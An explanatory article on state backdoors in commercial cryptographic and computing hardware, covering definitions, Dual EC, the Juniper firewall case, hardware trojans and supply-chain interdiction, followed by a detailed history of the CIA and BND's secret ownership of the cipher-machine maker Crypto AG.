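# State backdoors in commercial cryptographic and computing hardware: the documented and the alleged cases

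## What counts as a state backdoor, and where one can be inserted

A backdoor is a deliberate, undisclosed way to bypass a product's security. A state backdoor is one that a government places, buys or compels in products that other people rely on, such as cipher machines, network routers, encryption software and processors. Intelligence services want such access because well-built encryption is very hard to break by calculation. Each extra bit in a key adds a little to the work of encrypting a message but multiplies the work of breaking the encryption (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015, *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*).

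At least one government has funded this work as a regular programme. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, asked for $254.9 million and 141 civilian posts for fiscal year 2013 in *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a budget request leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The purpose was to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of commercial products, and the planned work included inserting vulnerabilities into encryption systems and influencing standards. The request contains no company or product names, so it proves that a programme existed but not which products it reached.

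### Backdoors, flaws and open doors

Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, define a backdoor as an intentional construct that is known to its implementer, is unknown to the user, and compromises the security the user expects. They break it into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. One of their examples is a D-Link router. Anyone who opened its settings page over the network (the input source) with a browser that identified itself by a particular string of characters (the trigger) skipped the password check (the payload) and gained the powers of a legitimate user (the privileged state). Part of the string, reversed, is "edit by 04882 joel backdoor". Rigged ciphers fit the scheme less well because they need no trigger in the device. Anyone who knows the weakness can record the traffic and decrypt it elsewhere.

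An accidental flaw can do the same damage. In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, disabled two lines of code in the encryption library OpenSSL because a checking tool had complained about them. Those lines supplied most of the library's randomness. Without them, affected machines could produce only 32,767 different pairs of keys, and the error went unnoticed for two years. Schneier and colleagues see no reason to think it was deliberate.

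Lawful-access features are deliberate, but their makers announce them. The Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993, had built-in key escrow, an arrangement in which the authorities hold copies of decryption keys. Lotus Notes, an office program of the 1990s, is harder to classify. Its international edition encrypted 24 of the 64 bits of every message key with an NSA public key, so the agency had to guess only 40 bits, while everyone else had to guess all 64. Lotus described the scheme in its technical documentation and presented it as an advantage. Schneier and colleagues nevertheless think that many customers may never have known of it, and Sweden alone reportedly had 400,000 to 500,000 users. The disclosure was weak because few buyers read such documentation, but the scheme still counts as announced.

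Remote management, which lets a company's technicians update or lock its machines from afar, also gives outsiders deep access. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, counts a mechanism as a backdoor only if it meets all three tests of intent, consent and access. By that definition, a management function that the owner knows about and has authorized is not a backdoor, but an undocumented command in the same software could be one.

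Intent is the hardest of these conditions to prove. Where a program compares the password with a secret one that its author wrote into the code, Thomas and Francillon regard the intent as plain. Where the weakness is a bug, they argue, technical analysis cannot show whether somebody planted it, which is all that separates a backdoor from an ordinary vulnerability. A competent saboteur will therefore prefer something that passes for a mistake. Investigators can also check the log of who changed which line, or compare successive versions to find a change with no legitimate reason, but even this may not identify a culprit. In 2003 an unknown intruder altered a repository of Linux source code so that any program could gain full control of the machine. Developers caught the change before it reached users, but they could not identify the intruder from the log. Hardware poses the same difficulty.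 Fisher, introducing the hardware specialist Joe FitzPatrick in *Q&A*, remarks that manufacturers' mistakes and planted backdoors can look much alike to an untrained eye.

### Documented, demonstrated, alleged

The product alone seldom shows whether a flaw was deliberate, so the cases differ greatly in how much anyone can know about them. A case is documented when it is shown by records or admissions from those who carried it out. The NSA's budget request documents a programme in this sense.

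A weakness counts as demonstrated if outsiders have reproduced it technically but its author or intent remains unproven. In 2015 the American network-equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues report buying one of the devices and modifying its firmware, the built-in software that runs before and beneath the operating system. They replaced a constant in the firmware with their own and then decrypted the device's connections from recorded traffic alone. The experiment showed that the weakness worked, but it could not identify who put it there.

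A case is alleged when it rests on testimony or accusation, with no physical or technical evidence open to inspection. The 2018 press reports about spy chips on Supermicro's server boards are an example. A laboratory proof that a method of sabotage would work is weaker still, because it does not show that anyone has used the method on a product.

### Keys and random numbers

A key is a secret number. The method of encryption is usually public, so the intended reader's only advantage is having the key, which everyone else must guess. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1996 researchers reported breaking web encryption of that strength within 30 hours on standard hardware. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

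These figures hold only if every value is equally likely. The random number generator produces the unpredictable numbers from which keys are made, and entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable such a number is. If a device picks evenly among N possibilities, the entropy is log₂ N. A 128-bit key chosen from all 2¹²⁸ values has 128 bits of entropy. If the device instead derives the key from one of 32,768 starting values, the key is still 128 bits long but has only 15 bits of entropy, which was roughly Debian's situation. An attacker who knows the method can compute all the candidates in advance and try each in turn, even if the encryption itself is flawless.

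Most random number generators gather a small amount of unpredictability and use a formula to stretch it into a longer series of numbers. The formula works on a secret internal state, and anyone who learns that state can compute all the numbers that follow. When two machines set up a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel across the internet, each sends the other a nonce, a random number used once, which an eavesdropper can often read. The generator that produces the nonce also supplies the secret values from which the machines calculate their keys. If a hidden mathematical relation lets the eavesdropper recover the internal state from the nonce, they can work out those secret values too.

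A saboteur has good reason to target the random number generator rather than the cipher. If a machine encrypts wrongly, the fault shows as soon as another maker's machine fails to decrypt its messages, but a random number has no correct value to check it against. Schneier and colleagues therefore judge a flaw in the generator "safer" for the saboteur than one in parts that defenders can test against other implementations. Statistical tests help little because they detect patterns in the output, and a good formula leaves none, even when somebody knows its starting value.

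### Where a state can act

Schneier and colleagues compare weaknesses on measures including how many people must take part or keep the secret, how many users become victims, and how narrowly the saboteur can target them. The stages of a product's life differ widely on these measures.

A state that owns the seller needs the fewest outside accomplices. American and German intelligence owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. According to Crypto Museum, when people noticed weaknesses, the firm usually replied that the algorithm was old and a better one was coming. Only the owners and a few designers need to know about the backdoor. The seller can expose every customer or, since it knows who is buying, supply weak machines to some and sound ones to others.

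A backdoor in a standard exposes the users of every product that follows the standard, including friendly governments. To insert one, the state must get a technical committee to adopt its design and manufacturers to build it in, though neither has to understand what it is accepting. The usual example is Dual EC, a random number generator that the American standards institute NIST published in 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe it as mathematically guaranteed to have a "skeleton key" that makes its output predictable to the holder. Both NIST and RSA, a security company that made Dual EC the default in its software library, have denied knowing of a backdoor.

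Inserting a backdoor during chip design takes the help of the engineers who draw the circuit or a supplier who sells them a finished block of it, and the change is then present in every copy of that model. Another released version of the NSA's budget request, quoted by the blog Financial Cryptography, includes the aim to "complete enabling" for certain encryption chips used in VPN and web devices, with the name blacked out. The word "enabling" does not show whether a backdoor was inserted. According to SiliconANGLE (2013), the agency had found ways into some chips either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. Only the first method would count as a backdoor.

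Inserting a backdoor into source code is easier. It may take only one employee with permission to change the code, as Debian's accident showed, or one intruder who gains that permission, as at Juniper. The company itself then signs the altered program and ships it to every customer who installs the release.

People who had no part in a chip's design can insert a backdoor during manufacture. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. Schneier (2013), in *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips*, discusses research on a trojan that adds no circuitry. It changes the doping of a transistor, the trace impurities that govern how it conducts, so that part of the circuit sticks at one value. The method could cut the entropy of the random number generator in Intel's processors from 128 bits to 32, about four billion possibilities, and the chip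 would still pass its self-tests. Schneier wrote that he had no idea whether the NSA had persuaded Intel to do this. An attacker would need the help of whoever prepares the masks, the templates from which a factory prints its chips. Nicholas Weaver, commenting under the post, estimated that altering two masks would be enough, and that an attacker inside the factory could therefore produce a small batch of altered chips instead of altering the whole production run.

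Implants, which are hardware or firmware added to a device after its design to give an outsider access, can also be installed at the factory. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) repeats estimates by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang that an implant attached by fine wires would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and one in a package hardly larger than the silicon would cost hundreds of thousands. The obstacle is installing implants in large numbers. SecuringHardware's *Hardware Implants* points out that putting malicious hardware on 10,000 systems begins with hiring people to do it, while malicious software can be spread to that many through system management.

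That labour matters less when the target is a single buyer. In interdiction, an agency intercepts equipment on its way to a customer and alters it, leaving other customers' equipment unchanged. The agency needs access to the parcel, for instance through a carrier or a customs office, but the manufacturer doesn't need to know. Schneier (2019) writes in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* that the NSA used the shipping process this way to subvert Cisco routers bound for the Syrian telephone company.

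An update can insert a backdoor after the product has been delivered. The state needs the maker's cooperation, or control of the maker's update system, and can then reach everyone who installs the update. Attackers distributed the NotPetya worm this way, in a fraudulent update to a Ukrainian accounting package. An update can also go to a few chosen machines. Robert Thau, another commenter on Schneier's 2013 post, noted that this would help an attacker because the processors in test laboratories would still behave exactly as advertised.

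An inspection at one stage can't rule out tampering at a later one. Huang (2019), in *Supply Chain Security Talk*, compares the buyer of carefully checked hardware to someone who runs source code through a trusted compiler and then sends the result unprotected over the internet. With software, the user can repeat the check just before running the program by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file and checking the signature. Hardware has no equivalent, because a full check would mean taking the chip apart and examining every transistor and wire, which would probably destroy it.

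### "Nobody but us"

A state that plants a weakness in a product everyone uses also endangers itself. As Buchanan explains in *Nobody But Us*, governments run the same operating systems, and terrorists carry the same phones as ordinary citizens. The American answer is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", the idea that a weakness can be built so that only its maker can use it. The NSA promised in its budget request that, to the consumer and other adversaries, "the systems' security remains intact".

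Mathematics can provide much of this exclusivity. To exploit Dual EC, an attacker needs a secret number that links two of its published constants. To calculate that number, an outsider would have to solve a problem whose difficulty elliptic-curve cryptography in general depends on. By contrast, anyone who found Debian's flaw could exploit it. A looser kind of NOBUS relies on superior resources. In the 1970s the NSA pressed for a shorter key in the American encryption standard DES, which ended up with 56 bits instead of 64, and many people have supposed that only the agency could search every possible key at the time. Such an advantage lasts only until other people's computers catch up. Buchanan thinks the American advantages behind NOBUS are under serious threat.

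The mathematical kind fails if the secret number leaks, and Juniper's case showed that an intruder can also replace the constant. The company had built Dual EC into its firewalls with its own constant, and it is unknown whether anyone ever held the matching secret. Around 2012 the intruders substituted theirs, and nothing in the generator's output revealed the change. Checkoway and colleagues observe in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that an intruder who has to build a backdoor from scratch must usually make far more invasive changes, at a greater risk of discovery. The NSA's promise that security "remains intact" therefore depends both on sound mathematics and on someone guarding the product's code for as long as it is in use.

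### Trust inside the chip

Computers increasingly rely on their own chips to detect tampering. Every later security check is designed on the assumption that one component, the root of trust, has not been compromised. Margin Research's *Firmly Rooted in Hardware* (2022) describes a root of trust held in memory that the manufacturer can write only once, from which the machine checks the signature on each piece of start-up software in turn. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which hardware and software it is running. Someone reading it remotely can rely on it only as far as they trust the chain of signing keys that leads back to the manufacturer. These mechanisms are themselves targets. The NSA listed "Exploit foreign trusted computing platforms and technologies"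 among the uses of its money in 2013. Trusted computing is the industry's name for machines that check and report their own state in this way.

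## Crypto AG under American and German control, 1951–2020

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments from 1952 until 2018. Its founder began limiting sales to suit American intelligence before the firm opened, and from 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it. The case is unusually well documented because the people who ran the operation wrote histories of it. In 2004 the CIA's historical branch finished a 96-page account titled "Minerva", after the agency's code name for the company, and in 2008 German intelligence officials compiled an oral history. Both leaked to the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF. Miller (2020) reports in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* that the two agencies declined to comment, but that American and German officials did not dispute that the papers were authentic.

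The Swiss parliament's Control Delegation (GPDel), which oversees the country's intelligence services, also obtained the Minerva history and read it alongside Swiss files. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepts the document as genuine but finds its passages on Switzerland often imprecise and in places provably wrong. The ownership of the firm and the weakening of its machines therefore count as documented. Claims about particular intelligence successes are less secure, since many come only from the agencies' own accounts of their performance.

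### From a handshake to a licence

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swede, grew rich in the Second World War, when an American factory built about 140,000 of his portable M-209 cipher machines for the US Army. He was a close friend of William Friedman, the American government's leading codebreaker. After the war most countries encrypted messages with Hagelin equipment, and the Americans could read them, but Hagelin was working on a much stronger model, the CX-52.

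Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, written by two historians of cipher machines who advised the journalists on technical matters, dates the first proposal to January 1950. Friedman suggested that, in return for $700,000, Hagelin sell only "readable" machines, meaning ones the Americans could break, and let the CIA control sales of the secure CX-52. Friedman's superiors did not trust Hagelin and rejected the plan, then rejected a revised version in June 1951. Miller, however, dates the first secret agreement to a dinner between Friedman and Hagelin at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1951. Both accounts can be right if the friends informally agreed to something their governments had yet to approve. Hagelin went home and acted as though he had a deal, passing on details of his customers and, in 1952, sending Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. The Americans could also threaten to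 ruin his sales by releasing surplus M-209s onto the market.

The two sides never put the understanding in writing, although they discussed it again in 1953, 1955 and 1957. Miller writes that Hagelin kept to it from the outset, but Crypto Museum reports that in 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he covertly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the denied list.

The NSA handed the matter to the CIA in 1958, and a plan to buy the company for $2 million failed the next year. On 10 November 1960, Hagelin signed a licensing agreement with the CIA instead. He could sell anything to NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland, and an attached chart governed sales to everyone else. Crypto Museum puts his compensation at $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, and Miller puts it at $855,000 plus $70,000 a year. The CIA also paid for marketing so that governments would buy from Crypto AG rather than a rival whose machines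 the NSA could not read. Under the agreement, Hagelin persuaded Brazil to exchange its unbreakable machines for a readable model.

Until then, the Americans had decided who could buy strong machines but had not altered them. Some officials had wanted to ask Hagelin to let them doctor his designs, but Friedman thought Hagelin would think that went too far. When the machines became electronic in the mid-1960s, Hagelin's staff had little experience designing circuits, and the NSA offered to do it for them.

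### The purchase of 1970

Hagelin was in his seventies when French and German intelligence approached him in 1967 about jointly buying Crypto AG, and he told the CIA. After two years of hesitation, much of it by the NSA, the Americans agreed to buy the company with the Germans on condition that the French were left out. Hagelin transferred the shares on 4 June 1970, and a memorandum of 12 June gave the CIA and the BND half each. The two agencies called the operation Thesaurus and renamed it Rubicon in 1987.

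The price was 25 million Swiss francs. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million, but Miller gives about $5.75 million. The lower figure is correct at the official exchange rate of the time, about 4.37 francs to the dollar.

The buyers hid their ownership behind a structure that Hagelin had set up to save tax. Crypto AG belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein, which had issued bearer shares. Such shares belong to whoever holds them, and no register names the owner. In Crypto Museum's account of the transfer, Hagelin's private foundation sold its rights in the holding company to a trust company in Munich. The trust company passed the ownership document to the office that managed the German government's property, which the BND often used as a cover. That office gave the document to the BND, which then assigned half the shares to the CIA. The Liechtenstein law firm Marxer and Goop,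 which acted as owner on paper, could see only the trust company, and the trust company could see only the German property office. Neither had any sign of American involvement.

The lawyers may have guessed more than this arrangement was meant to reveal. According to the BND history, as Miller quotes it, the firm received its annual fee "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance". The German engineering company Siemens had backed out of becoming a co-owner, but it agreed to pose as the owner if anyone pressed the question. This was believable because Siemens already advised Crypto AG on products in exchange for 5 per cent of its sales.

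Outside technical advice let Crypto AG's owners influence its designs without explaining why to the staff. Germany's cipher authority, the ZfCh, sent its requests to Siemens, whose advisory board passed them to Crypto AG. NSA specialists visited the factory as consultants from Intercom Associates, a CIA cover company. They also supplied algorithms to the American electronics firm Motorola, which built them into products for Crypto AG. The ANOM encrypted phones that the FBI later sold to criminals similarly relied on a seller working for the eavesdropper.

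Very few people inside the firm knew of the CIA's role. Miller reports that Sture Nyberg, who ran the company day to day, was the only member of the new board who did. Heinz Wagner, who succeeded him in 1976, also knew, as did Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the partners recruited around 1980 to design weak algorithms and defend them to customers and colleagues. Widman set the conditions that he would not produce readable equipment for some customers and that he would share the technical secrets with Swedish intelligence. Hagelin's son Bo, who handled sales in the Americas, never learned of the purchase and died in a car crash later in 1970. Most of the 250 or so employees made, sold and repaired the machines in good faith.

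### How a weak machine could look strong

A cipher machine of this kind combines the message with a stream of key. In simplified form, if pᵢ is the i-th letter of the message, numbered from 0 to 25, and kᵢ is the shift that the machine applies to it, the encrypted letter is

cᵢ = pᵢ + kᵢ (mod 26),

where "mod 26" means that the count returns to A after Z. The receiver's machine has the same settings, so it produces the same shifts and can subtract them. If the stream of shifts repeats, so that kᵢ = kⱼ, subtracting one stretch of encrypted text from another cancels the key:

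cᵢ − cⱼ = pᵢ − pⱼ (mod 26).

The codebreaker is left with the difference between two pieces of ordinary language and can separate them by guessing likely words. A good machine's stream must therefore run for a very long time without repeating and contain no other pattern.

In Hagelin's mechanical models, the shifts came from a set of wheels with pins around their rims, which the operator set as active or inactive. On the M-209, every wheel moved one step per letter. The smallest had 17 positions, so its pins repeated every 17 letters, and codebreakers could search for regularities at that interval. The CX-52 had interchangeable wheels that stepped irregularly, which defeated the existing codebreaking methods. But some settings made the wheels repeat after a short cycle, which made the machine easy to break, so its security depended on how each customer set it. The NSA and the CIA exploited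 this in the 1960s by rewriting the instruction manuals to give different customers different advice on how to operate the machine securely.

One variant, the CX-52/RT, took its shifts from a punched tape of random characters instead of the wheels' key stream. The user was supposed to use each tape only once. If the tape is truly random and as long as the message, no calculation can recover the text. By 1969 only Argentina was still using a machine that resisted attack, and Crypto Museum thinks it may have been a CX-52/RT.

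Around 1965 the NSA's Peter Jenks altered the CX-52 to eliminate its short cycles. The wheels now ran for a long time before repeating, so anyone who checked for the old fault would have found a real improvement. But the wheels' motion only looked random, and Jenks could predict it. Hagelin knew this and kept quiet. Crypto AG advertised the altered machine, the CX-52M, as a more secure version, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

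Jenks applied the idea to electronics next. The basic part was the shift register, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step the contents move along by one place, the bit at the end becomes part of the key stream, and the circuit fills the empty cell with the sum of certain other cells. For a register with 16 cells the rule is

sₙ₊₁₆ = a₀sₙ + a₁sₙ₊₁ + … + a₁₅sₙ₊₁₅ (mod 2),

where each a is 1 if the circuit uses that cell and 0 if it does not. If the designer chooses the cells well, the stream runs for 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 bits before it repeats, contains almost equal numbers of zeros and ones, and passes simple statistical tests. Yet anyone who knows 32 bits in a row can write down 16 equations for the 16 unknown values of a, solve them and predict the rest. The codebreaker gets those bits wherever the wording of a message is known, such as a standard greeting, because subtracting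 the known text from the encrypted text leaves the key. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack.

That register is far simpler than anything Crypto AG sold. The company's designs combined several registers in more complicated ways, so the NSA could choose combinations that resisted the attacks a customer was likely to try but were vulnerable to its own method. Miller reports that the rigging sometimes cut the codebreakers' work from months to seconds. They still had to intercept the messages and needed fast computers.

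The NSA delivered its first logic for an electronic machine, the H-460, in March 1965, five years before the purchase. Miller dates the machine's release to 1967. According to Crypto Museum, it was repeatedly delayed and not announced until 1970, and the Italian army then ordered 280 machines but returned the 82 it received because they kept failing. Siemens redesigned the hardware, and the machine went back on sale in 1972. In its successor, the HC-500 series, the NSA's algorithm ran as software on a Motorola microprocessor, so the owners could later change the cipher by replacing three memory chips.

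Crypto AG made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest, and customers could not tell them apart with ordinary tests. The CSE-280, a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army, used a cruder method, hiding the key in the synchronizing signal at the start of each transmission. Crypto Museum knows of no other Hagelin device built that way.

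A capable mathematician with access to the design could sometimes find the weakness, which was a problem for the owners. Jenks had meant his HC-500 algorithm to last at least 20 years. In February 1979, two years after the first machines went on sale, the Crypto AG engineer Jürg Spörndli worked out that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it. Widman's 1981 replacement withstood even an advanced known-plaintext attack, but according to Crypto Museum it was just as exploitable as before. By the late 1980s the NSA expected such designs to become much harder to produce, because university researchers were publishing on cryptography and foreign governments were reading their work.

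### What the agencies read

According to the leaked papers, by 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the share would have been 29 per cent or less. By 1980 it could read 82 per cent of traffic from the older mechanical Hagelin machines, half of the CX-52 traffic and 96 per cent of traffic from the electronic models that the partners had influenced. It could read only about 7 per cent of traffic from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor the partners did not control. These are internal estimates by an agency with an interest in the programme's success, but the difference between 96 and 7 per cent is too large to attribute to exaggeration.

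Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis that began in 1979, told the Post that President Carter often called him then to ask how Ayatollah Khomeini's government was reacting to American messages. Inman said he could answer "about 85 percent of the time" because the Iranians and their Algerian go-betweens used Crypto AG devices. This is a first-hand admission, but the percentage is his recollection four decades later, and it refers to how often he could answer Carter, not to the share of messages decrypted. Crypto Museum puts the number of Iranian messages decrypted in 1988 at 19,000, or 80 to 90 per cent of the country's traffic. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) gives more than 19,000 for the whole Iran–Iraq War, which may be the 1988 figure with the year omitted.

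Accounts of Argentina in 1982 conflict. According to the CIA history, the Reagan administration gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's Crypto AG machines during the Falklands War, though Miller notes that the history does not describe what kind of information it was. Crypto Museum, following the Dutch professor Bart Jacobs, writes that the NSA refused to help the British and that the Dutch navy instead shared its ability to read the machines, after which British codebreakers did the work themselves. The Americans may have handed over finished reports while refusing to explain their methods, but neither account establishes this. Argentina also used inherently weak voice scramblers, so an unscrambled conversation would not prove that anyone had broken the cipher machines.

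Libya offers the best public evidence that somebody was reading the messages, but the least direct evidence of how. After a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman in a West Berlin discotheque in April 1986, President Reagan said in a televised address that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the attack a week before it and had reported its success to Tripoli the day after. He could hardly have known this without decrypted messages, but he did not say which machines had encrypted them. Although Libya was one of Crypto AG's largest customers in 1981, a former BND officer recalled that it had also bought Gretag equipment. Because the NSA could read little Gretag traffic, the messages more likely came from Crypto AG machines.

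Outsiders cannot check any of this against the intercepted messages. Kornbluh, who campaigns at the National Security Archive in Washington for the release of such files, points out that the messages and the reports based on them remain classified.

Accounts of the operation also disagree on its size. Some give over sixty countries and others more than 120, probably because they are counting different things. Miller's "more than 120" is the number of countries that bought from Crypto AG at any time, including friendly governments that received secure machines. Crypto Museum lists the 62 states, plus the United Nations, that the leaked papers name as targets, and warns that the real list is probably longer. Kornbluh conflates the two counts when he writes of espionage on "more than 100 nations that purchased them". Neither total is the number of countries whose messages the agencies read.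 Nigeria, for example, bought a large shipment, but no intelligence followed for two years, and a company representative who investigated found the machines in a warehouse in their original packaging.

Besides Crypto AG's two owners, the Dutch, Danes, Swedes and French could break its ciphers, as could the Swiss from the 1990s. The weakness was therefore never a "nobody but us" weakness in the mathematical sense.

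### Repairs that the owners did not want

The firm's own engineers were often the first to notice that something was wrong. They would design a strong algorithm, and then a manager would tell them to replace it with one from outside the firm that they could see was weaker.

Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired machines for customers. He fixed the algorithm of the MCC-314, a device for encrypting many channels at once, after Austria and Yugoslavia found its weakness in 1974. Later he corrected the CSE-280 for Syria. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, a reprint from the Post's investigation, reports that the NSA complained that Syrian diplomatic traffic had suddenly become unreadable, and that Wagner then dismissed Frutiger. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him quiet on the payroll. In a 2020 interview with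 a Swiss newspaper, Frutiger claimed instead that he had known everything, cooperated with the agencies, and then resigned for reasons of conscience.

In 1977 the former head of development also went to the Swiss federal police. According to GPDel, he told them that German and American intelligence owned the firm and ordered it to weaken the machines meant for export, which was correct. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and the office proposed obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. It took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring state. A year later the office's specialists reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the machine was rigged and they had an insider's accusation to guide them. The one anomaly they found was that the circuit's logic did not match the description in the user's manual.

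Mengia Caflisch, an engineer Wagner hired in 1978, soon broke the HC-500 cipher and began designing strong ciphers herself. By the time the NSA had learned that her HC-740 was unbreakable and had prepared a chip to weaken it, production had gone too far to stop. The company made 50 secure machines, and the owners allowed their sale because the buyers were banks.

Customers found weaknesses too. By 1976 Italy and Egypt had discovered the weakness in the H-460. Wagner recalled the machines and gave each country its own new algorithm, which the NSA could still break with more computing. In 1978 Egypt complained about another model, the T-450. Spörndli devised a fix that would have made it secure, but management sent the Egyptians the NSA's fix instead. That same year, Yugoslav officials showed two visiting Crypto AG employees how they had broken the MCC-314.

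In June 1979 Argentina's navy found the HC-500 weakness on its own and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. He immediately offered the NSA's replacement chips. The navy accepted, but it also asked to be able to attack neighbouring countries' machines without Crypto AG warning those countries.

### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Hans Bühler was Crypto AG's top salesman and did not know that he was selling rigged equipment. He flew to Tehran on 14 March 1992, and at the end of the month the company learned that Iran had arrested him on charges including spying and bribery. Whether the machines were the reason for his arrest is unclear. Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG* includes Bühler's statement that his interrogators asked about rigged devices, but according to the museum's longer history of the operation, the Iranian authorities never raised such a suspicion in the case. The CIA later concluded that Iran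 had probably wanted a hostage to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested.

Iran set Bühler's bail at $1 million. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House overruled it the next day. The BND then paid the whole sum through its cover. Bühler returned in January 1993 after nine months in prison, told the press that the company's machines contained backdoors, and lost his job in March.

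The affair persuaded the Germans to withdraw. They had been uneasy for years about spying on European partners, the company no longer made the profits that had paid for other BND operations, and exposure now looked likely. In December 1993 the BND agreed to leave, and on 30 June 1994 it handed over its shares for $17.1 million, which left the CIA as sole owner. According to the CIA, it continued to share the results with Germany, but a BND officer said that the Americans changed some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer break them.

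In March 1994 Bühler said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company, and the journalist Res Strehle published a book on the case. The Swiss police questioned Bühler and 20 other current or former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could report alleged tampering first-hand. The police did not open criminal proceedings, and they stated in their final report of May 1995 that they had failed to establish who owned the firm. They had traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital.

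From the autumn of 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service, the SND, knew that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. When the police asked, the SND told them it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company. GPDel found that the SND had put its own intelligence-gathering and its relations with the Americans ahead of the criminal inquiry, without the authority to do so.

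The best evidence to reach the public in those years came from the Baltimore Sun. On 10 December 1995 it described the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola, where Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer, had discussed a new machine with Crypto AG staff. The German magazine Der Spiegel published similar accounts from former staff in 1996. The company's chief executive, Michael Grupe, blamed disgruntled employees and called the rest "pure invention". His successor, Armin Huber, cited the Liechtenstein holding structure as proof of independence, arguing that it made outside involvement impossible. Crypto AG could also point to the police inquiry, which had been inconclusive, and in 1997 it obtained a letter from the police summarizing the result.

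### How long suspicious customers stayed

Crypto Museum and Miller allow a rough estimate of how long customers stayed with Crypto AG after they first had good reason to doubt it. The estimates run only to the last sign that a country was still a customer, so they are minimums. It is unknown when most countries stopped buying.

| Customer | Reason for doubt | Later sign of purchase or use | Interval |
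|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | Found the MCC-314 weakness, 1974 | Still using Crypto AG machines in the late 1980s | More than 10 years |
| Italy | Found the H-460 weakness, by 1976 | Among the largest customers in 1981, still a user in the late 1980s | At least 5 years of buying, more than 10 of use |
| Egypt | Found the H-460 weakness, by 1976 | Still a user in the late 1980s | More than 10 years |
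| Argentina | Found the HC-500 weakness, June 1979 | Went on buying after the 1982 war | More than 3 years |
| Iran | Reagan's address, April 1986 | Received Bühler on a sales trip, March 1992 | Almost 6 years |

Crypto AG stayed in business for 22 years after the Baltimore Sun's report, and more than a dozen countries were still using its products in 2020.

One reason is that the repairs, though limited, were real. A customer who had found an attack received a new algorithm, tried the attack again and saw it fail. The firm usually blamed the algorithm's age, an excuse Widman could give easily because the faulty algorithms dated from before his time. The Argentines believed him when he told them after the Falklands War that their enemies must have broken the voice scramblers, which were widely known to be insecure, and that the HC-500 machines were safe.

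Customers also had trouble finding a safer supplier. When Chile threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence. He was confident of this because the NSA had influence over the decision. Egypt eventually switched to the Austrian firm Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled at the time. According to the leaked papers, more than a dozen other manufacturers were under some degree of Western control. Gretag was the main exception, and Crypto AG's owners ran smear campaigns against it. The sales staff also had other methods, and one executive travelled to Saudi Arabia with ten Rolex watches in his luggage.

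The countries that escaped this eavesdropping had either never bought Crypto AG's machines or learned to make their own. The Soviet Union and China never became customers because they suspected the firm had Western ties. Saddam Hussein insisted on Iraqi-made equipment, and Crypto AG lost most of its business in Iraq.

### Disclosure and the Swiss inquiry

By the 2010s strong encryption was available in ordinary software, and Crypto AG was worth much less to the CIA. In early 2018 the owners sold its assets. Managers took over the Swiss business as CyOne, and the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought the international business and the brand. Linde says he did not know about the CIA's involvement. The leaked histories do not cover how that involvement ended, so Miller relies on current and former officials to date its end to 2018.

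The Post, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published their findings on 11 February 2020, and GPDel opened its inspection two days later. Important Swiss files turned up in a former command bunker that the intelligence service had converted into a private archive. They showed that the SND began collecting technical details of the weak ciphers in 1993 for its own codebreaking. After 2001 it continued with the Americans' consent. GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions. It found the cooperation lawful but thought it wrong that no defence minister before the incumbent had been told.

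Linde's new firm suffered most of the immediate damage. The government had suspended the firm's general export licence before the story broke, and in July 2020 the press reported that it was laying off 83 of its 85 employees. GPDel considered the suspension unjustified. The inquiry also uncovered a second Swiss company that had sold rigged equipment, which SRF identified as Omnisec. Omnisec had taken over part of Gretag's business in the early 1990s.

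GPDel also asked whether Switzerland had been a victim. It believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because they could examine the devices and even influence their design. It thinks a government can do that only with suppliers that develop and manufacture domestically, and it called buying encryption from foreign suppliers irresponsible.

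## Access by rule: the Clipper chip and export-grade radio ciphers, 1993–2025

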